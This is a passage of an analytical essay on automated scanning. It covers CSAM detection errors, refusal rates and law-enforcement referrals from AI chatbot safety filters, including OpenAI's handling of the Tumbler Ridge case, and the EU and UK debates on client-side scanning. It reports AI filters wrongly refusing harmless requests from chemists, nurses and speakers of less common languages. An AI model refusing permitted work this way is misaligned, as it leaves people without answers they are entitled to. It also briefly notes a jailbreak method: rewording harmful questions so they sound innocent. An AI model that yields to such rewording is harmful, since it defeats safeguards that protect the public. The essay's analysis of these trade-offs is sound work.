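The accused can lose an account within days and wait months for someone to clear them. The 2026 EU regulation calls for complaint procedures, especially for people whose innocent content a company has removed or reported, but a right to complain doesn't guarantee that the company will reverse its decision. In the EU, Google restored none of the 378 accounts whose owners appealed in 2022, 10 of 297 in 2023, and 19 of 216 in 2024. Many of the rejected appeals may have come from real offenders, so we can't tell how many innocent people Google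 turned down.

Abused children also suffer if the reports about them wait behind thousands of useless ones. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to work through NCMEC reports that they had not prioritised, some from as far back as 2018. A child who was eight when a company sent one of those 2018 reports could have been 13 by the time an officer dealt with it.

### The case for sending imprecise reports

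Child-protection organisations reply that a wasted report takes up an officer's time, while a missed case may leave a child with an abuser for years. On this view, a system can be worthwhile even if most of its reports are wasted. The Commission's 2025 report makes a similar argument. It does not judge scanning by a fixed number of children rescued, and concludes that companies' reports helped identify thousands of children and remove millions of images and videos. Removing an image helps the victim even if the police never find the person who shared it.

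There is good evidence that the reports are useful. Münch said that 75% of leads allow the police to identify a suspect, and according to the earlier Bundestag document, a considerable part of German detection work relies on NCMEC's reports. Their usefulness also explains why child-protection groups worry about encryption. Between 2022 and 2024, reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1 million to 344,000, and some of the missing reports would presumably have led to abusers.

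The number of children rescued is much less certain. EU countries counted 22,473 identified children in 2024, but Germany accounted for 19,344 of them, and its figure includes cases unrelated to the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified from NCMEC reports, found six, or one for every 3,000 reports. Denmark found 105, or about one for every 100 reports. The gap is so wide that the two countries probably count differently.

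Patrick Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls the data collection a total failure and objects that the Commission can't link scanning to convictions. The Commission admits that its data are incomplete and insufficient to determine whether scanning is proportionate. That weakens its case for scanning, but missing records aren't evidence that the reports led to no rescues.

The most precise scanning is not necessarily the most useful for rescuing children. Hash lists often contain pictures of victims whom the police identified years ago. Romania told the Commission that it had identified no victims because most of the material was already known internationally. New images and grooming are more likely to lead the police to a child who is in danger now, but scanners detect them least reliably.

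## What do false alarms cost when the filter stands between a user and an AI model?

A scanner's mistake may lead to an innocent person losing an account or coming under police investigation, while a mistake by a filter on an AI model usually just leaves the user without an answer. As with scanning, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. But a refusal takes up only the user's time, so a company can wrongly refuse a great many requests with little harm to itself. This changes once the company uses the filter's flags to decide whom to investigate, ban or report.

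### What the refusal rates measure

Sharma and colleagues ran their 2025 chemical-weapons filters on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The filters raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because that count is so small, sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

The newer system's rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, which normally means the filter records what it would have done without blocking anyone.

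The 0.38% and 0.05% figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts conversations, which can contain many queries, and the other counts single queries. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older two-filter design, so the new design can't explain most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two designs in between had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

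The false-positive rate may depend more on the range of forbidden topics than on the filter's design. Sharma and colleagues also applied their improved method to rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone.

If a service handles a billion exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 refusals a day. Some of those refusals are correct, so the refusal rate isn't a false-positive rate. (Anthropic's announcement described the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused.) With the same symbols as for scanning ($b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate), the refusal rate is

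$$r = bd + (1-b)f$$

Anthropic has published $r$ but not $b$. The table shows what the 500,000 refusals could consist of if the filter catches 95% of prohibited requests.

| Share of requests that are prohibited | Correct refusals per day | False alarms per day | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 950 | 499,050 | 0.050% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 490,500 | 0.049% | 1.9% |
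| 1 in 2,500 | 380,000 | 120,000 | 0.012% | 76% |

The false-positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate, whatever the base rate is. The precision could be almost anything.

For a filter that only refuses, the false-positive rate is more useful than precision because it determines how often an innocent user is refused. At a rate of 0.05%, a user who sends ten queries a day would get about two mistaken refusals a year, and probably wouldn't mind much. Precision matters when someone has to act on each flag, as reviewers and police do with scanning.

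### Who gets the refusals

Some users can get more refusals than the average of two a year, and others fewer. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, the low-compute check on the model's internal activity, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

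Suppose the company's average refusal rate is 0.05%, and chemists and biologists send 1% of all queries but receive half of the refusals. Their refusal rate is then 2.5%, so a chemist who asks 40 questions a day is refused about once a day. Everyone else's rate is 0.025%, or one query in 4,000.

Sharma and colleagues built some of this inequality into how they tuned the filters. They looked for the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. This is a sensible way to tune a filter, but it allows up to ten times as large an increase in the false-positive rate for people whose innocent questions sound alarming.

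Many people have such questions. A nurse may need to know what dose of a common drug is fatal, a security researcher may need to understand a piece of malware, and an abuse survivor may want help writing a court statement about what happened. How often a filter blocks the answers they need depends on which categories the company filters, and neither team breaks down its overall rate by occupation.

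Speakers of less common languages may also get more refusals, because a filter has usually learned from fewer examples in their language. Sharma and colleagues translated some of their training examples, which should help. But a company that tracks only its overall refusal rate could easily miss a problem in one language. If a language with 0.1% of the traffic had ten times the usual refusal rate, the overall rate would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.0505%.

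Other wrongful blocks occur even when the filter applies its rules correctly. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. A historian or a school-safety officer would lose the same details as someone planning an attack. OpenAI is also limiting what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, even when the question appears harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI predicts which users are under 18, so adults it mistakes for teenagers will lose those answers too.

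### Rephrasing, appeal and vetted access

The quickest remedy is to rephrase the question, which takes less than a minute and often works if an innocent question happened to sound alarming. If each of the 500,000 refusals in the example took a user one minute, the total would be about 8,300 hours a day, though each user would lose very little time.

Attackers rephrase too. In the first bug-bounty programme, one of the two main methods that worked was rewording a harmful question to sound innocent. Making a filter more forgiving of second attempts will therefore help the attacker as well as the nurse, but if a company counts repeated refusals against an account, it will sometimes penalise honest users for trying to explain themselves.

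An appeal is too slow to help when a filter blocks a single answer. The chemist will probably have found the answer in a textbook before anyone reviews her question. Appeals make more sense for bans. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises users a review of enforcement decisions.

A company can also verify a professional's identity and loosen the filter for that person's account. This could help the people who get the most refusals without weakening the filter for everyone else, though it would also give attackers a reason to steal vetted accounts. Vetting would work best for people whose employer can vouch for them, and less well for students, independent researchers and anyone who doesn't want to give an AI company proof of identity.

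None of these remedies does much for someone who doesn't know that a filter intervened, or who gives up after one refusal.

### When a flag reaches a person

If a company had people read every refused exchange, it would face the same workload problem as scanning. At three minutes per conversation, reviewing 500,000 refusals a day would take 25,000 hours, or more than 3,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A conversation also takes longer to judge than a picture. A company therefore has to choose which flags to review, usually by looking for higher scores, more serious topics or repeated flags.

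Anthropic has said it could investigate people who repeatedly set off its weapons filters. If it does, a refusal that barely inconvenienced a user at the time may later be used as evidence against their account.

OpenAI has described in more detail how it handles signs of possible violence. Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern of earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

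OpenAI treats self-harm differently. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, it directs suicidal users to crisis lines and, to respect their privacy, does not automatically refer them to the police. It may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

Reviewers who read the whole conversation have an advantage that Google's reviewers didn't have with the two fathers' medical photos. They may be able to tell that a user is writing a novel, but they still can't see whether the user owns a gun, has threatened anyone or is lying.

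Reviewers also may not know who is typing. When OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users to police, Futurism asked how the company would stop someone from impersonating another person and typing threats to get that person raided. This attack resembles a deliberate hash collision but requires no mathematics, only an account that appears to belong to the victim. The reviewers would see a real threat and might correctly conclude that it met their criteria.

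### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, as DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Canadian police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

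OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary (2026)), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

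The Wall Street Journal reported that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

The classifier had correctly raised an alarm. The miss came at the next stage, when people applied a strict criterion to what they had read, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

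The ban also had limited effect. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. A ban blocks only one account, and the company may then no longer see what the person is planning.

Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later. The police would have had to find her, judge the threat correctly and have legal grounds to act.

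O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to police if it found the account today. Reviewers no longer expect a user to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, get better at detecting returning users, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems.

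According to O'Leary, work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which would be before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have been worthwhile, since the company had already found those users worrying enough to ban.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The province sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company had failed to warn police about conversations it had flagged, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

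The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. In October OpenAI asked a court to review the commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). For now, the public account of the decision comes largely from OpenAI and from press reports about its staff.

### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much effect the new criteria had or how often the referrals were right.

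If ChatGPT had 500 million users that quarter and half of the 200 referrals were mistakes, OpenAI would have wrongly referred one user in five million. Hardly any automated system could be that accurate at recognising something so rare, so the human reviewers are probably discarding most of the flags they see. It is not known how many of the discarded flags are for people who are dangerous.

A Florida case shows how much the police depend on what an AI company sends them. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man who had told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to a USA Today story relayed in Chinese by IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The local police received two months of his messages and went to check that the woman was safe. She had kept screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty in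 August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and got eight years' probation.

A farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed his conversations to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. A court may yet find that the danger was real, but his lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI supplied only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

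The Florida police also received only the user's side of the conversation, but the woman's screenshots gave them separate evidence. Without such evidence, ChatGPT's missing replies could matter a good deal. For example, the meaning of "I'll do it on Friday" depends on whether ChatGPT has just asked about a murder or about what happens in the next chapter.

OpenAI's October changes add a step between refusing an answer and calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. Like other thresholds, requiring several conversations won't do much to protect a crime novelist, whose work may set off the filter every day for the same reason.

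The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to including the number of bans, the number of conversations ended automatically, or the errors in its age predictions.

### Reports to NCMEC

OpenAI reports far more users for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than for planned violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, while its referrals for violence come to about two a day. The gap partly reflects the law, since American companies have to report apparent CSAM they find, whereas OpenAI sets its own criteria for reporting possible violence.

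During the same six months, OpenAI received only 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, plus 28 emergency requests. So most of what the authorities learn about users from OpenAI seems to start with the company's own detection rather than a police request.

OpenAI's figures don't show how useful its NCMEC reports are. The reports cover 126,226 pieces of content, but the company doesn't say how many users that content came from or how many reports led to an investigation. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one item, and that the total includes follow-up reports.

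A report's usefulness probably depends on what the user did. If someone uploads a known abuse image, the police get much the same evidence as from any other online service. If someone asks a model to write a sexual story about an invented child, there may be no victim to find, and the story may not be illegal in the user's country. If many of the AI companies' reports concern fiction, the share that is relevant could easily be lower than the roughly 50% that German police found for NCMEC reports in general, and the total number of reports wouldn't show this.

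### Which mistakes the company pays for

*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to its users and others, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge. Courts have not yet decided whether a company is liable for failing to warn the police, but the possibility of liability alone gives companies a reason to report more people.

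Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance $p$ that a user is dangerous. Let $L$ be what the company loses if it stays silent about a dangerous user, and $W$ what it loses if it reports a harmless one. Reporting is cheaper for the company when

$$pL > (1-p)W, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{W}{W+L}$$

If failing to report a killer costs the company $100 million and a wrongful report costs it $10,000 in staff time and complaints, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Among users who only just pass that threshold, 9,999 out of 10,000 would be harmless.

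The company's $W$ leaves out most of the damage, including the police officers' time and the 54 days that an innocent man might spend in custody. It also leaves out the effect on people who have violent thoughts but would never act on them. Some may stop talking about those thoughts at all if they expect a chatbot to report them, and ChatGPT will have no chance to calm them down or direct them to help. If all this came to $100,000 per wrongful report, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

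That threshold is still low, and it's not obviously unreasonable. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, and most people would accept many unnecessary police visits to prevent that. But a report is only valuable if the police can act on it. If they prevented one in five of the attacks they were correctly warned about, the benefit of reporting would fall by four-fifths and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 200. Large numbers of weak reports would also make each good one less likely to get attention, as German and Swedish police have found with CSAM.

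Penalties for ignoring a flag push companies to report more of what they find, but they could also lead companies to check less. British Columbia's case relies on OpenAI having flagged the conversations. If a company never checks for violence, a plaintiff has no ignored warning to point to.

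## What did lawmakers decide about scanning private messages, and on which arguments?

After four years of argument, EU governments no longer want to force messaging companies to scan everyone's messages. EU law currently lets companies scan unencrypted messages, and a permanent law is still under negotiation. The UK, by contrast, gave its regulator the power to order scanning in 2023, though ministers promised restraint in using it. The technical findings about hashes and errors influenced these decisions, but the legal limits on searching people who are not under suspicion probably mattered more.

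### The case for scanning

The most detailed defence of client-side scanning came from two British officials, Ian Levy of the National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of its parent intelligence agency, GCHQ. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), they complained that people argued about online child abuse as if it were one problem. They separated it into typical situations, such as offenders swapping known images, an adult grooming a child, and teenagers sending each other nude pictures. Checking images against a list might work for known images, while grooming might call for software that warns the child without reporting anyone.

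Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be done safely in many of these situations. To stop a government from tampering with the list, they suggested that child-protection groups in several countries vouch for its contents, much as Apple had planned. They sensibly asked what each measure does about each kind of abuse, which few people on either side have done. But they were judging designs that nobody had run on millions of phones, and researchers have since found much better attacks on the hashes.

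Child-protection groups argue mainly from the scale of the abuse. The charity Terre des Hommes, in *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), cited 1.5 million reports in 2022 and argued that police need such reports to find children currently being abused, stop old pictures from circulating, and catch offenders. Many of those reports are useless to the police, but a company that can no longer see what its users send cannot file the useful ones either.

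The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also wants scanning to be compulsory. When Denmark proposed a voluntary system in October 2025, the IWF welcomed the legal certainty but said voluntary detection would not be enough. A voluntary system depends on each company's willingness to scan, as Apple's low number of reports suggests.

Supporters answer the charge of mass surveillance by saying that a court would be involved. The European Commission's 2022 proposal required a risk assessment, preventive measures and then an order from a court or independent authority. *Myth Busting Facts on EU CSA Regulation* (2023), published by ECLAG, a coalition of children's organisations, argued that these steps made misuse "virtually impossible". That claim is too strong, because the court would have decided whether a service was risky enough to scan, without needing evidence against the people whose messages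 the company would then search. A court order also wouldn't stop a hacker or a dishonest employee from misusing the system.

Supporters have also answered the warning that attackers could frame people with false matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* compared this to setting off a false fire alarm, which society punishes without abolishing the fire brigade. It added that making a false match without access to the database takes far more time and resources than pulling an alarm. The first point is reasonable, provided the police can find the culprit. The second is weaker now, because researchers have since found much faster ways to produce false matches.

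### The case against scanning

Abelson and 13 colleagues, including several of the inventors of modern cryptography, published the first version of "Bugs in our Pockets" in October 2021. They concluded that no design could substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people's privacy and security at undue risk.

Abelson and colleagues mainly argue that client-side scanning is bulk interception. A wiretap normally requires suspicion of a particular person. The proposed scanners would run on everyone's device and search messages before encryption, so encryption would give no protection from the search. They therefore say that governments should treat scanning like wiretapping, and that countries that prohibit bulk interception must also prohibit bulk scanning. They contrast bulk scanning with installing a scanner covertly on a suspect's phone, or on an ex-offender's phone by court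 order.

A supporter can object that a wiretap lets someone listen to everything, while Apple's system would have told Apple nothing about almost all of its users. This difference makes the comparison weaker for list matching than for a classifier that has to evaluate every message. In the interim regulation of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council nevertheless accept that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of *all* users of a service, but not that it must therefore be illegal.

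Abelson and colleagues also object that a scanner makes the phone less secure. Most phones have vulnerabilities, and a scanner would add a program that can read private content and report on it. They expect that hostile governments, criminals and abusive partners could exploit it. They consider a scanner more invasive than older proposals to give police a key to encrypted messages, because it can also reach files that have never left the phone.

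This seems to me their most convincing argument, though they don't estimate the size of the added risk, which would depend on the design. A phone's operating system can already read nearly everything on the phone, so a small matching function inside it might add less risk than a separate program from a government contractor.

Abelson and colleagues argue that determined offenders would get around the scanner while everybody else lived with it. The attacks on perceptual hashes show that evasion is possible, but nobody knows how many offenders would attempt it. In an admission that helps supporters of scanning, Abelson and colleagues also say that companies may have a financial reason to adopt end-to-end encryption, because it relieves them of much of the cost of moderating content.

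In December 2026 scientists sent EU negotiators an open letter, the fifth since 2023. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) counted 594 signatories on 1 December, and Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, reported more than 650 a day later. ("Chat Control" is the critics' name for the EU law.) The signatories say perceptual hashes are "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", and that there is no reliable way to detect new abuse images or grooming in end-to-end encrypted messages. They also worry about governments searching for critical memes, and about teenagers, for whom they consider sending sexual pictures a normal part of growing up.

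The letter is strongest on new images and grooming. The signatories warn that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's private data. Their arithmetic is right, but list matching makes far fewer errors. They also compare scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. A list matcher is more like a camera that can recognise only particular scenes someone has already recorded.

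### Where the two sides agree

The two sides agree on more facts than their language suggests. Both accept that reports from scanning lead police to some offenders and children, that producing those reports involves checking vast numbers of innocent people, and that end-to-end encryption prevents a company's servers from scanning messages. They disagree about some predictions, such as how many offenders would evade a scanner and whether safeguards would survive political pressure.

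Better measurements would not settle the remaining disagreements. Even if a scanner made no mistakes and nobody could ever change its list, some people would still object to a machine searching their messages without any reason to suspect them, while others would see no harm in a search that reveals nothing to anyone. A parent whose child appears in abuse images and a journalist with confidential sources may also weigh the same risk very differently.

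Privacy does not always conflict with child protection. Victims want the pictures of their abuse kept private. *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful*, by Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman, points out that a measure that protects one group may expose another to harm. Parliament and Council also note in the EU's interim regulation that abused children need confidential ways to reach a trusted adult or a lawyer.

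### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The Commission's May 2022 proposal would have required companies that received a detection order to search for known images, new images or grooming. Encrypted services were not exempt. The Progressive Post argued that complying would effectively break end-to-end encryption, although the proposal did not say so explicitly.

The European Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. It accepted detection orders, but only against particular users or groups, for a limited time, as a last resort and with a judge's approval. It also wanted to protect end-to-end encryption. In 2021, before the Commission made its proposal, a study for one of Parliament's committees had recommended monitoring only suspects.

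The Council, which represents national governments, took two years longer. *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, describes one camp that wanted compulsory scanning even of encrypted messages and another, led by Poland, Czechia and the Netherlands, that opposed it. Seven countries in a row failed to broker an agreement. Denmark, which had belonged to the first camp, finally removed compulsory scanning from the draft, and the governments agreed on a common position on 26 November 2025.

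This left Parliament wanting to *require* companies to scan a few people's messages, and the Council wanting to *allow* companies to scan everyone's.

| | Must companies scan? | Whose messages? | For what? | Encrypted messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Commission proposal, 2022** | Yes, if ordered | Everyone's on the service | Known images, new images, grooming | Included |
| **Council position, 2025** | No | Anyone's, if the company chooses | Known images, new images, grooming | No duty to scan or decrypt |
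| **Interim regulation, July 2026** | No | Anyone's, if the company chooses | Known images, new images, grooming | Excluded |
| **Parliament's demands, November 2026** | Yes, if ordered | Specific users' | Known images | Excluded |

Negotiations between the EU institutions began in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, negotiators had settled almost everything except detection (Tar, 2026, *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*).

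Their agreement on encryption is less clear. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that a leaked draft from May recorded a provisional agreement to leave encrypted content out of the law. But the 22 June note in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes encrypted communications as *included*, with a clarification that the law does not weaken or circumvent security measures and does not oblige anyone to decrypt messages or give access to them.

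Either version rules out an order to break encryption. But under the version in the Council's note, an encrypted service could still have other duties, such as assessing the risk of abuse, and it would be less clear whether a company could choose to scan on users' phones.

### The legal tests

Three legal arguments did most of the work against compulsory scanning.

**Proportionality.** Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit the right to privacy only if it respects the essence of that right, serves a legitimate aim, and goes no further than the aim requires. Nobody disputes that protecting children is a legitimate aim, but a general scanning order would search the messages of millions of people with no connection to any crime.

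In a 2020 case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of all users' traffic data (who contacted whom, when and from where) only while a country faces a serious threat to national security. The content of a message usually reveals more than traffic data, and the court gives fighting even serious crime less weight than protecting national security. A law to scan everyone's messages for evidence of crime would therefore be hard to defend.

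Officials reached similar conclusions about the 2022 proposal. EPRS's *CSAM Complementary Impact Assessment* (2023), a draft study for Parliament, predicted that detection orders would help protect children but would probably fail the proportionality test. The Council's lawyers also considered suspicionless scanning of private communications illegal. Meister reports that they raised the same objection to the voluntary version in 2026, because it would still be a general search of private communications, but saw no problem with scanning public content.

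Supporters of scanning can also cite *K.U. v Finland* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Finland because its confidentiality rules had prevented police from identifying the person who posted a sexual advertisement about a 12-year-old boy. Under that ruling, governments have a duty to protect children online, and privacy must sometimes give way. But the police in that case wanted to identify one person after a known offence, which is much closer to what Parliament wants than to scanning everyone.

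EU law forbids governments from imposing a general obligation on online services to monitor what users transmit or store. The Commission's proposal came close to such an obligation, and the draft study for Parliament found that it conflicted with the ban. The EU could pass a law that makes an exception, but the Court of Justice has tied the ban to fundamental rights that ordinary legislation can't remove.

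The ban covers only obligations to monitor, not a company's own decision to scan, which helps explain the appeal of voluntary scanning. But this doesn't solve the proportionality problem, since users lose the same privacy either way. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, made this point about the current negotiations, saying that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become compatible with the rule of law just because it is voluntary for the provider (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

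Russia's security service ordered the messaging app Telegram to provide information that would let it decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying that it could not do this without weakening encryption for everyone. Another Telegram user, Anton Podchasov, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v Russia* (February 2024), the court found a violation of the right to private life. It held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if it meant weakening the protection of all users.

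The judgment doesn't settle the question of client-side scanning, because the court has not ruled on whether scanning messages before they are encrypted undermines encryption. Supporters can say that a scanner leaves the encryption intact, while Abelson and colleagues would answer that searching a message before encrypting it defeats the purpose of encryption. The judgment came three months after Parliament adopted its position, so it can't have caused that position, but it gave opponents a strong new argument in the Council.

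### What the 2026 gap showed

Voluntary scanning of messages also needs a legal basis in the EU, because it conflicts with the rules on confidential communications. A temporary exemption had allowed it since August 2021. The Commission proposed a two-year extension in December 2025, but Parliament wanted to narrow the exemption considerably, and two rounds of talks in March failed. Parliament then rejected the extension, and the exemption expired on 3 April 2026.

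In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), 247 organisations, child-protection groups among them, declared that Europe was switching off its detection of online child abuse. Several large companies nevertheless kept scanning. Meister wrote in June that they were doing so even though it had been illegal since April at the latest, and linked to a statement by Google.

We therefore can't learn much from the gap about what happens when scanning stops. If reports held steady, it was probably because companies kept scanning, so we couldn't conclude that scanning makes no difference. If reports fell, the cause might be the spread of encryption, which had already been reducing them for several years. To separate these effects, we would need monthly figures for each service and a record of which companies stopped scanning and when.

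Better evidence comes from an earlier gap, between December 2020 and the following August, when new EU rules had made voluntary scanning of messages legally doubtful and the exemption had not yet begun. Facebook switched off much of its scanning of European messages, and NCMEC said its reports about the EU fell by more than half. The drop shows that scanning produces a large share of the reports, but not how many children went without help because reports were missing.

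Parliament and the Council closed the second gap in July 2026. Parliament had rejected the Commission's version of the extension, but the Council took the unusual step of adopting its own, which forced a second reading. Parliament amended the text on 9 July to exclude end-to-end encryption, and the Council accepted the change. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028.

Under Parliament's wording, the regulation doesn't apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because a client-side scanner checks a message before the phone encrypts it. Without them, a company might have argued that the exclusion didn't cover a message that wasn't yet encrypted when it was scanned.

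The regulation also excludes audio and requires a person to confirm any suspected new image or grooming before the company reports it. Companies must keep errors as low as possible, but the regulation sets no numerical limit. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), the Council said that accepting the encryption exclusion now did not commit it to the same exclusion in the permanent law.

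### What was still in dispute in December 2026

The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but in the first days of the month they still disagreed on the central questions.

- **New images and grooming.** A German diplomatic cable from 18 November, summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), counted at least nine governments that wanted companies to be able to look for both as well as for known images. France and Hungary would not give up grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches for known images only.
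- **Targeting.** Parliament insisted on searching only specific users. The Council wanted companies to remain free to scan everyone.
- **Judicial approval.** Parliament wanted a judge to approve each search in advance, which makes little sense for scanning that a company does on its own initiative across a whole service.

Parliament's restriction to known images would keep errors low, but it would exclude the material most likely to lead police to a child in danger now. Governments also doubt that targeted orders would help much. Meister reports that governments argue that if the police already suspect someone, they can ask the company for that person's data and examine it themselves. The objection is fair, though a targeted order might still help with a group whose members the police can't yet identify.

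A much weaker argument on the Council's side came from Spain's representative, who pointed out that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The videos were presumably public, since campaigners could find them, and hardly anyone in these negotiations objects to scanning public posts.

The disagreement over encryption also returned. Reuter reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, would remove explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning. Another idea under discussion was to combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this a ridiculous compromise because it would give supporters of scanning both things in dispute.

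*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Ireland had also considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and appealing to the leaders of its political groups, although Ireland denied having contacted them. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF urged the Irish government to reach agreement "without delay". If the talks fail, the interim regulation will stay in force until April 2028, so neither side has to accept a bad deal this month to keep voluntary scanning legal.

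### The British power to order scanning

The UK created the power to order scanning first and left the technology for later. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use "accredited" technology to find CSAM in private messages as well as public posts. It can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop or obtain such technology. Ofcom doesn't need a judge's approval, but it must first get an expert report and consider whether the order is proportionate.

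Signal threatened to leave the UK if it had to undermine its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would refuse to comply. In September 2023, shortly before the bill became law, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government said its position had not changed.

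Both descriptions are partly right. The statement made an early order against an encrypted service unlikely, because the government had effectively admitted that suitable technology did not yet exist. But ministers kept the power to issue one. A later government could decide that scanning had become feasible, and the power to make companies develop the technology could help make it so.

Before Ofcom can order a company to use any product, ministers have to approve accuracy standards and someone has to accredit the product against them. Ofcom consulted on the standards and on its own guidance from December 2024 to March 2025. It can't avoid this process by using its ordinary codes of practice, because the Act doesn't let those codes recommend that companies scan private messages. The British approach at least requires a standard of accuracy, unlike the EU's interim regulation, though good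 laboratory results don't guarantee good precision on a real service.

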